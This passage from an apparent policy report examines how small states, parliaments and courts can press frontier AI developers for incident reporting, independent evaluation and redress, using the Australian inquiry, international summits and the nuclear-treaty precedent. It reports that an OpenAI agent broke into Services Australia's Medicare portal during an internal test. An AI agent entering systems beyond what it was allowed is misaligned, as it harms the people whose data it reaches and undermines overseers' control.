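Blocking is the remedy a small state can deliver most reliably alone. It can also write compensation into its own purchase contracts and withhold payment if a supplier refuses to compensate it. Requiring a deposit would let it collect modest fines, as long as the developer considers its market worth the trouble. It can make local importers and app makers liable, though they may be less able to pay than the developer. It would need another government's help or consent to force a developer to retrain a model, imprison an American executive or claim damages from Washington.

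If the claimants in the Kenyan case against Meta win and an American court enforces the judgment, people in other poor countries would have good reason to sue at home. If they win but can't collect, insurance or a deposit would look more useful than another liability law. The first claims under the EU's directive should show whether judges treat a chatbot's answer as a defective product, and whether a developer's representative has to pay. Australia's new law would be tested if a company promptly reported a serious intrusion. If the regulator could still make that company pay for the damage, and other companies kept reporting afterwards, that would suggest Australia can get both evidence and redress.

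## What a seat in international bodies is worth

Kenya endorsed the declaration of the first AI safety summit in 2023, joined a network of AI testing institutes in 2024 and signed a leaders' call for control of frontier models in September 2026. None of these steps entitles it to see a developer's test results or delay a release. Members can do much more in some such bodies than in others, though governments like to present membership as influence.

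### Five grades of participation

A place in an international body can bring a government up to five things:

1. Its delegate attends and can usually speak.
2. It receives information, such as test results or incident reports, that outsiders don't get.
3. It sets the agenda by choosing the topics or writing the first draft.
4. It votes.
5. Its experts take part in verification, which means checking whether a company or another state has kept a promise.

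Verification is usually the hardest to obtain, because a developer or host state has to show its secrets to foreigners. Information can be worth more than a vote. In August 2026, Australia had a vote in the UN General Assembly but didn't know about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI already knew about. A warning that month would have helped Services Australia more than a resolution.

| Body | Who can take part | Most that a non-host state gets | Known effect on developers or host states |
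|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Governments and companies that the host invites | The agenda, if it hosts | Several developers published safety frameworks |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, sitting as individuals | A vote on who sits | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Attendance and a chance to speak | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, the EU and eleven other negotiating states; later, states the parties agree to invite | A vote among the parties | None |
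| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members | Information and joint tests | None |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | No seat | The two governments agreed to warn each other of serious incidents |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Ireland, endorsed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Chile, Rwanda and the United States as signatories, but not China.

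Seoul also provides the best evidence that a summit changed what developers do. There, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first in the month of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably explains the timing. But the companies chose their own danger thresholds. The promise also came out of talks with the two hosts, Britain and South Korea, so Rwanda's signature on the ministers' statement probably made no difference to what the companies promised.

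Hosting an AI summit lets a country choose the theme, but not make a superpower accept obligations. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India moved the discussion towards access and development, and leading developers made a voluntary promise to improve their tests in more languages. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, which was non-binding. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, used the summit to reject global governance of AI.

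### Two UN bodies

The appointment of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of the few cases in which small states have outvoted a country with leading AI companies on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote didn't oblige the United States or any developer to give the panel evidence, so its members have to work mainly from published research. Because they sit as individuals, governments also can't instruct their own nationals on the panel.

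The panel can still draw attention to problems that developers neglect. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that one member, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, says models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. An African health ministry could use that finding to justify asking a supplier to run tests in the country's own languages.

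The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is open to every UN member. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in an AI debate before. Those countries benefited from attending, and they could meet officials who face the same problems. But the Dialogue produces discussion and summaries, which developers don't have to act on.

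### The Council of Europe convention

Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) argue that international AI governance marginalises the priorities of the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live. For example, the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that negotiated its Framework Convention on AI included none from Africa and, as Schwab and colleagues note, none from South or Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland.

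States that miss the drafting are at a lasting disadvantage. Those that took part may sign the treaty, but any other outsider can join only by invitation once it is in force, and every existing party has to consent. Ghana would have to accept a text it didn't help write.

A seat at the negotiations would still have given African states little control over developers. The United States was one of the eleven, and it pressed to leave private companies out of the treaty. In the final text, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities but can decide how to deal with the risks from private companies. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The convention may protect people from their own governments' use of AI, but it doesn't give any party the right to inspect companies such as OpenAI.

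Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical way for excluded countries to gain influence. A regional position would be particularly useful where the region already has a seat. The African Union has been a full member of the G20 since 2023, so Kenya, which has no G20 seat of its own, could raise a demand there through the Union.

### The network of testing institutes

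The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 with the EU and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya wasn't among the governments that announced the plan in Seoul that May, but it had joined by the first meeting in November. Its membership shows that a country with little money for testing can get in, at least if the other members want it there.

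On paper, the network offers more than the summits do. The UK government said at the outset that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". Australia and the United States both belong to it, yet Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email. The network depends on what each institute can find out in its own country, so American officials may not have known about the breach either. The network's joint tests bring members closer to verification than any other body in the table does, but those tests have used open models.

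### The leaders' call of 21 September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, decided to act after researchers at leading companies warned publicly about how fast AI was being developed. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at the UN General Assembly.

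The text, which is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
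3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two people signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Støre, Stubb and Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, came first. The others were Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and leaders or foreign ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

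The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). South Korea and Taiwan did not sign either, so the Netherlands was the only signatory among the main chip-supply states.

The first request is the strongest, but it doesn't specify who would make testing mandatory. Only governments can do that, and the signatories didn't commit to passing such a law. The EU already has one, and the other signatories could have promised to require the same tests in their own markets. In the third request, they agreed only to explore the idea of an institution. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but notes a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need.

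It is hard to find a developer that changed its plans because of the appeal. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct a week earlier, and that Anthropic had announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September. OpenAI published its own safety proposals on the day of the launch. The leaders welcomed such initiatives but can't claim to have caused them.

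### What followed by December

Nine more countries soon signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. On 28 October Støre and Stubb met online with leaders from 31 countries. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states will study safer uses of AI and possible international mechanisms.

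The most practical idea at that meeting came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports securely. He wants it to include near misses, which EU and Californian law leave out. Airlines study near misses to prevent accidents. Countries could begin with incidents in their own agencies and companies, but they would still need a developer's cooperation to cover events inside it.

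Some of the follow-up happens between pairs or small groups of countries. On 12 November Britain and Norway said they would explore having their AI institutes work more closely, including by sharing good practice on testing and what they know about the risks of advanced models (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway could learn more from that arrangement than from a large meeting, because Britain's institute has tested unreleased models. Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

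France, which hadn't signed in September, launched the "Paris call for AI safety and security" on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the governments behind it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

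The Paris call is the first of these texts to bring states and leading developers together on independent testing, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It adds a public directory of non-sensitive test results, which would help countries that can't run the tests themselves. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement had no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If those governments put that condition into law, companies would have to accept the principles to sell to a large group of buyers.

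Barbados then showed how a very small state can set an agenda by hosting a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November. There, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The organisers never intended to adopt a treaty. To explain why poorer countries want help, Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites a UN official's figures of about 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of around $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

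Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right to switch off an AI system to be a condition of her government buying it. She could write that into a contract without waiting for the UN.

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything at the Bridgetown summit.

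### The talks between the United States and China

Four days after the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, the United States announced that it had agreed with China to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before travelling to China that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

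Two of those aims closely match the leaders' second request, for shared incident reports and trusted evaluation. But only the United States and China are party to the agreement. If an American agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing could expect a warning through the channel, whereas after a similar break-in at a Kenyan bank, Kenya would have to rely on the developer or hope that Washington passed the news on.

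The appeal almost certainly didn't produce the dialogue. The two governments had said in May that they would reopen talks on AI safety, and The Straits Times reports that on 20 September, the day before the appeal, senior officials promised further talks.

The dialogue has produced some results. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but so far only the American side has described the agreement. On the day of the meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes,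 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump therefore seems willing to discuss safety with a rival that has frontier models, but unwilling to let countries without them write rules for American companies.

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a wider agreement. One advantage of the G20 is that both superpowers belong to it. Norway, Singapore and Barbados aren't members, and even a member's seat isn't secure. South Africa is a full member and was one of the original signatories of the leaders' call, but Trump said in November 2025 that he wouldn't invite it to the 2026 summit in Miami.

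### Ireland and the nuclear treaty

Supporters of diplomacy by small states can point to a strong precedent. In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed in the UN General Assembly that countries with nuclear weapons should not supply them to others. The United States and many of its allies abstained, and he withdrew the text. He kept reintroducing the idea, and in December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over nuclear weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire such weapons.

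In the first two articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states with nuclear weapons agree not to transfer them, and states without them agree not to acquire them. Ireland had proposed the same exchange in a 1961 UN resolution, and its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, was the first minister to sign the treaty. Ireland had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry to bargain with, but it could vote and propose texts at the UN, as every member can today.

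Ireland had no seat on the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that negotiated the treaty itself. The committee's members included Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so African states took part in the nuclear negotiations of the 1960s, though they had no part in drafting the AI convention sixty years later. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear treaty in 1967. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger language on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament talks.

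### What the nuclear powers wanted

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasons to want the treaty. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the following decade, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union was determined to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. A deal became possible once the United States gave up its plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its NATO allies. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while nearly every other country gave up the right to have them. Ireland had offered wording for this bargain before the superpowers wanted it.

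The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement to stop frontier models from spreading to more countries. The United States has shown interest in something similar through its chip controls and its cut-off of foreign users in June 2026. China has less reason to agree, since its companies gain customers abroad by publishing strong models openly. Kenya would give up little under such an agreement, because it isn't building a frontier model, but the agreement would put no new limits on OpenAI or Anthropic.

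The signatories of the September appeal want outside checks on companies that already have frontier models. The closest parallel in the nuclear treaty is the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later they still have their arsenals. So the treaty is better evidence that small states can help stop a technology from spreading than that they can restrain the states that already have it.

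Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which carries out nuclear inspections (Anews). The comparison has the same weakness. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it suited Washington to promote civilian nuclear power while checking that buyers didn't use it for weapons. IAEA inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they offer. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect data centres in Norway and Kenya, but could inspect OpenAI's only if the United States offered them. The IAEA also tracks uranium and plutonium, which are much harder to copy or hide than a file containing a trained model.

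The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that small states can take part in verification once the great powers accept it. Its inspectors come from many countries, and states without nuclear weapons hold most of the seats on its 35-member board. With AI, the United States and China lack a reason to let outsiders in, and they would need one to accept a broker between them too.

Ireland's first proposal took ten years to lead to a treaty, far longer than the one year Guterres has given UN members. That experience supports AlgorithmWatch's objection that companies would carry on as before during long negotiations. A small state may get quicker results by designing something the host states already want. Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, so they need to decide what counts as serious and what a warning should contain. If Singapore's pilot produced a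 form that worked, the two governments could adopt it without accepting any outside authority, and other countries could ask developers to send them the same form.

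## How citizens and parliaments can hold their own governments to these demands

An Australian who wants OpenAI to report its agents' intrusions sooner can't order the company to do so, but she can vote, write to her member of parliament or send evidence to an inquiry. Her MP can question ministers and vote on laws. Ministers can propose a law and fund a regulator, which can then give OpenAI an order. The demand fails if anyone along the way drops it. Regulators have the most trouble with the final step because the company is abroad, but many demands never get that far because a government has its own reasons not to press them.

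### Why a government may not press

Investment is the most obvious reason. Australia's Labor government wants American AI companies to do research there, The Straits Times reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic were waiting for approval of data centres while ministers decided how to respond to the Medicare breach. Voters are less keen on AI. In an August 2026 JWS Research survey, 44 per cent of Australians saw it as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. But few people vote on AI alone, so a minister may fear losing a large investment more than disappointing voters.

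Security ties have a similar effect. Australia relies on American intelligence, and its agencies want early access to new models. Ministers also know how quickly a country can lose access, because the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June.

Some governments don't know enough to ask the right questions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in his cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said the minister had since raised everyone's understanding far above where it was a few months earlier.

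People who understand the technology may also work for AI companies. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest, though she didn't claim that it had changed any decision.

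A government may have mistakes of its own to hide, too. Services Australia, which ran the breached portal, took 12 days to contact OpenAI after receiving the company's email. The agency then helped conduct the government's review of the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The prime minister's department led that review, and the other participants were also public bodies. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave national security as the reason. Some of the findings may well describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But his deputy, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good", and nobody outside government can check that claim without the findings.

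### Getting a foreign executive to answer

A committee of the Australian parliament can summon anyone in Australia, but it can't compel a witness to come from California. If a person refuses a summons, either house can imprison them for up to six months or fine them up to A$5,000. The fine for a company can be up to A$25,000. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026).

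Two older cases show that a parliament's power over a foreign witness depends heavily on whether the witness is in the country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a British committee investigating Facebook, and the committee could do nothing about it. That November Ted Kramer, the head of a small American software company that was suing Facebook, visited London with confidential Facebook documents from the lawsuit. The House of Commons had him escorted to Parliament, where officials warned him he risked a fine or prison. He handed over the documents, and the committee published many of them in December. In 2019 Zuckerberg also ignored a summons from a Canadian committee, which then voted to summon him again if he ever entered Canada.

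Witnesses who attend an inquiry may still say little. The Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI complained of the companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" (TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). Its chair, Tony Sheldon, said watching executives from Amazon, Google and Meta dodge questions was like sitting through "a cheap magic trick" (ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'*).

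Kwon was more forthcoming in 2026. Besides apologising, he said that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to make its models behave as intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee had no way to verify that figure.

Parliament has more power over its own officials. The federal police did not say whether anyone had reported the breach to them as a crime until the inquiry asked in writing. They answered that nobody had, which showed the public that ministers had not made the referral they had considered.

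### The Australian inquiry

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, five weeks before Albanese announced the breach. The opposition Coalition proposed the committee (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the government agreed. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) lists the committee's subjects, which ranged from security and copyright to productivity. The public had until 14 September to send submissions, and the final report was due by 30 November.

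A petition on the campaign site GetUp objected that this left only 16 working days for submissions, and that the two major parties dominated the committee, which had one independent member. It also suggested, without offering proof, that the parties had already settled the findings. The short deadline did keep citizens from raising the breach in submissions made on time, because Albanese made it public ten days after submissions closed.

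On 12 October, six days after questioning OpenAI, the committee sent early advice to the prime minister. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) and UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* report its main recommendations on safety:

- Independent experts should work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents.
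- Developers whose models or agents operate in Australia should track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines.
- The Australian Signals Directorate should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.
- The government should immediately review how it protects its own data.
- Someone should monitor the risk that AI helps people develop biological weapons.
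- Parliament should have a continuing inquiry to monitor AI and review new rules quickly.

The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter. Support from both main parties makes the proposals more likely to survive a change of government. But the committee's independence was soon questioned. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator worried about interference.

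### What the government accepted

Albanese responded on 10 November, 29 days after the letter. He said the government would put mandatory safety and security protections for frontier AI into law through its planned Australian AI Standards. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have six duties, as Piper Alderman sets them out:

1. Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
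2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Maintain and publish a safety and security framework.
6. Respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. If parliament passes the duties in a strong form, Australia would join the EU in requiring developers to let outsiders evaluate their models. Almost no other country without leading AI companies requires this.

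Each duty matches a recommendation in the committee's letter, but the committee can claim at most to have influenced the content of the mandatory AI standards. Webb and colleagues note that Albanese had already signalled such standards before the committee existed. If the government did vet the letter, some of the match may be the government's own work.

The announcement also left out most of what a company would need to know to comply. The government hasn't defined a frontier company, whether by training compute, capability or revenue. It hasn't said what counts as a serious risk or an incident, how many hours "rapidly" means, how large the penalties are, or whether directors could face them personally. It gave no starting date. Earlier in the autumn the government aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, but by November it planned to introduce the bill in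 2027.

On the same day, the government accepted recommendations from its own review that are no firmer on reporting than on the proposed criminal offence. The third is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published review creates no new duty. The Standards' promise of mandatory notification is stronger, but it needs a law.

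Albanese announced all this at a press conference. According to Head Topics, his cabinet had agreed the rules only that morning, and journalists couldn't read the details before they questioned him. A ministerial statement to parliament, with the documents released the day before, would have let MPs ask what timeframe "rapidly" meant.

### What the final report added

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, was published by 24 November, and one of its 46 recommendations calls for a standing committee on AI. Unlike a select committee, which ends once it has reported, a standing committee continues and can call ministers back to explain what happened to a promise. Parliament's audit committee had already recommended a similar body in 2025, a statutory joint committee on AI for "effective and continuous Parliamentary oversight" (Parliament of Australia's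 *List of recommendations*).

The report also proposes that evaluators work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities, which should include internal tests like the one that led to the Medicare breach.

The government's plan is vaguer. Information Age reports that officials said the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The institute doesn't answer to OpenAI, so it would meet the basic condition for independent evaluation. But it belongs to the industry department, whose minister also wants AI companies to do well in Australia. The regulator's independence will depend on who appoints its head, who can dismiss that person, and whether a minister can cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. The government has said nothing definite on any of these.

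OpenAI and Anthropic train their models abroad, where Australian evaluators have no right of entry. The committee suggests that developers could meet the same requirements abroad through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on the American institute, or on others whose access the US government can interrupt, as it interrupted the British institute's access in September.

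None of the 46 recommendations changes the law. By convention, the Australian government should respond to Senate committee reports within three months and House ones within six, so a response to this report would be due between late February and late May 2027. It has missed such deadlines before. The Senate's first AI inquiry reported in November 2024 and recommended an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. By then it was moving towards narrower rules, and by August it had ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy.

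The response to the October letter came about 17 times faster, although the subject was similar and parliament's powers hadn't changed. The difference was that an American agent had entered a health portal, the story had led the news for weeks, and the companies had said they would welcome a reporting rule. An inquiry seems to work best when it has a proposal ready as the public becomes angry, so campaigners can't count on another four-week response when there is no scandal.

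### What critics say Australia traded for investment

The sharpest complaints concern copyright. AI companies say Australia would have to change its copyright law before they could train frontier models there. Artists have urged Labor not to weaken their copyright protection, and Albanese promised they would keep control of their work and be compensated. The committee's final report says AI companies "must pay for that Australian content first", but doesn't expressly recommend that they get permission. In a dissenting report, Senator Pocock argued that the companies should have to seek permission, and that parliament should leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce it (Piper Alderman).

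Others think Australia is asking too little in return for its land and electricity. The committee told the government to consider ways of sharing the economic gains from AI companies and data centres. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science objects that the committee's report recommends no concrete way to do so. It proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators to pay for public computing. The academy would benefit from the levy, since its members do research that needs public computing, but citizens and parliament could hold a minister to a fixed percentage much more easily than to a promise to consider options.

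Several Australian AI experts also wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. The lack of a prosecution is weak evidence that he was protecting a data-centre deal, because prosecutors would also have struggled to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

The government announced tougher safety duties while the companies were still seeking approvals, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply trading lenient rules for investment. The bill will be a better test. If "independent evaluation" comes to mean evaluation by someone the company chooses, and this happens soon after a large investment announcement, the critics will have a strong case. MPs could prepare for that by asking ministers now to publish the dates of their meetings with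 AI companies and what each company asked for.

### Audits and requests for documents

An audit office checks how public bodies spend money and whether they follow rules, and reports to parliament rather than ministers. Australia's audit office found some years ago that more than half of the federal agencies using AI had no policy to govern it, according to InnovationAus' *Govt AI use to go under the microscope*. Parliament's audit committee took up the finding, which led to its 2025 report. In April 2026, two months before the agent entered Services Australia's portal, the committee held a hearing with a session on emerging technologies, including AI. The programme issued through Medianet (2026) lists Services Australia in a different session.

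Auditors could examine why Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion and why staff read OpenAI's email a day and a half late. In a year, they could check whether departments had acted on the 18 recommendations. They couldn't inspect OpenAI's records, and they usually report after the damage is done. But audits are one of the few ways for outsiders to test a claim such as Marles's about good protections without publishing the secret details.

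Anyone can also request documents from an Australian agency under freedom-of-information law, and the agency normally has 30 days to decide. A request could cover a minister's letters to OpenAI or the notes of a meeting with Altman. Agencies can refuse to release cabinet papers, some business secrets and documents that would harm national security, so a request for the full Medicare review might well fail. A request for only the dates when each office learned of the breach would have a better chance. Such dates can be useful. Without the ones in the emails parliament has already published, OpenAI and Services Australia could each have blamed the other for the whole delay.

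Kenya's constitution goes further on paper, giving citizens a right to information held by the state and to information held by another person if they need it to exercise or protect a right. A Kenyan patient whose hospital used an American model could invoke this right to ask the supplier for the model's test results. If the supplier had no presence in Kenya and ignored her, she would face the same difficulty as anyone trying to enforce a judgment against a foreign company.

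### What courts can do, and the Kenyan example

Courts can rule that a government has broken the law, but they rarely tell it what to demand from a foreign company. The nearest precedent is a climate case from 2019, in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law and on a target that scientists and governments broadly accepted. Nobody has agreed on a similar target for AI, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, so a judge would have little to measure a government against.

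Kenyans have used parliament, a regulator and the courts against Tools for Humanity, a company that Altman co-founded. Its Worldcoin project scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to stop in May 2023, but it carried on until the interior ministry suspended it in August. A parliamentary committee questioned its chief executive, Alex Blania, that September and recommended shutting down its operations. Police dropped their investigation in June 2024. In May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil-rights group, the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected unlawfully.

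The regulator's first order achieved little for three months, and MPs' recommendations didn't settle the matter. The group went to court after the police had lost interest, and it won a remedy two years after the regulator's first order. A poorer country can therefore hold a company to account if several people are able to revive a stalled case. But this company had scanners, staff and customers in Kenya, and its chief executive went to Nairobi. A frontier developer that only sells subscriptions over the internet would be harder to hold to account, and one of its agents could enter a government server without anyone in Kenya knowing.

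### How Britain's parliament compares

Britain has a stronger testing institute than Australia but has promised less legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The committee objects that developers are far too free to pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in the report, including duties on developers to look for risks. British governments are supposed to answer such reports within two months, in this case by mid-November.

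A second committee, on business and trade, invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. It published its letters and some questions it might ask, such as whether the companies accepted mandatory reporting of safety incidents (UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). Publishing questions beforehand helps the public notice when a witness avoids one.

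The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. According to the MPs, the government has no statutory right to see models and no power to halt a deployment, companies don't have to report incidents, and there are too few controls on what they do with unreleased models. Australia discovered the same gap in controls on unreleased models through the Medicare breach. The MPs praise the AI Security Institute but don't think the voluntary cooperation it depends on is enough.

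On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the chairs of the parliamentary committees and read out parts of a letter from the institute. In it, the institute warned, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. MPs heard a warning that might otherwise have stayed private, though Burnham chose which passages to read. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

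Burnham said he wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. But he presented these as aims for an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that G20 leaders would adopt in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain could require incident reports much sooner through its own law. A government that makes a demand only at summits gives its parliament nothing to vote on, and can blame other countries if the demand fails. A British MP could ask Burnham whether he will legislate if there is no agreement in Manchester.

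Ireland already has the kind of specialised committee that Australian MPs want. Its parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, published in December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*). Several American developers have their European offices in Dublin, so Irish MPs have more potential witnesses nearby than Australian MPs do. But the number of recommendations is little evidence of influence, and the committee will have to choose a few to pursue.

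### A public record of each demand

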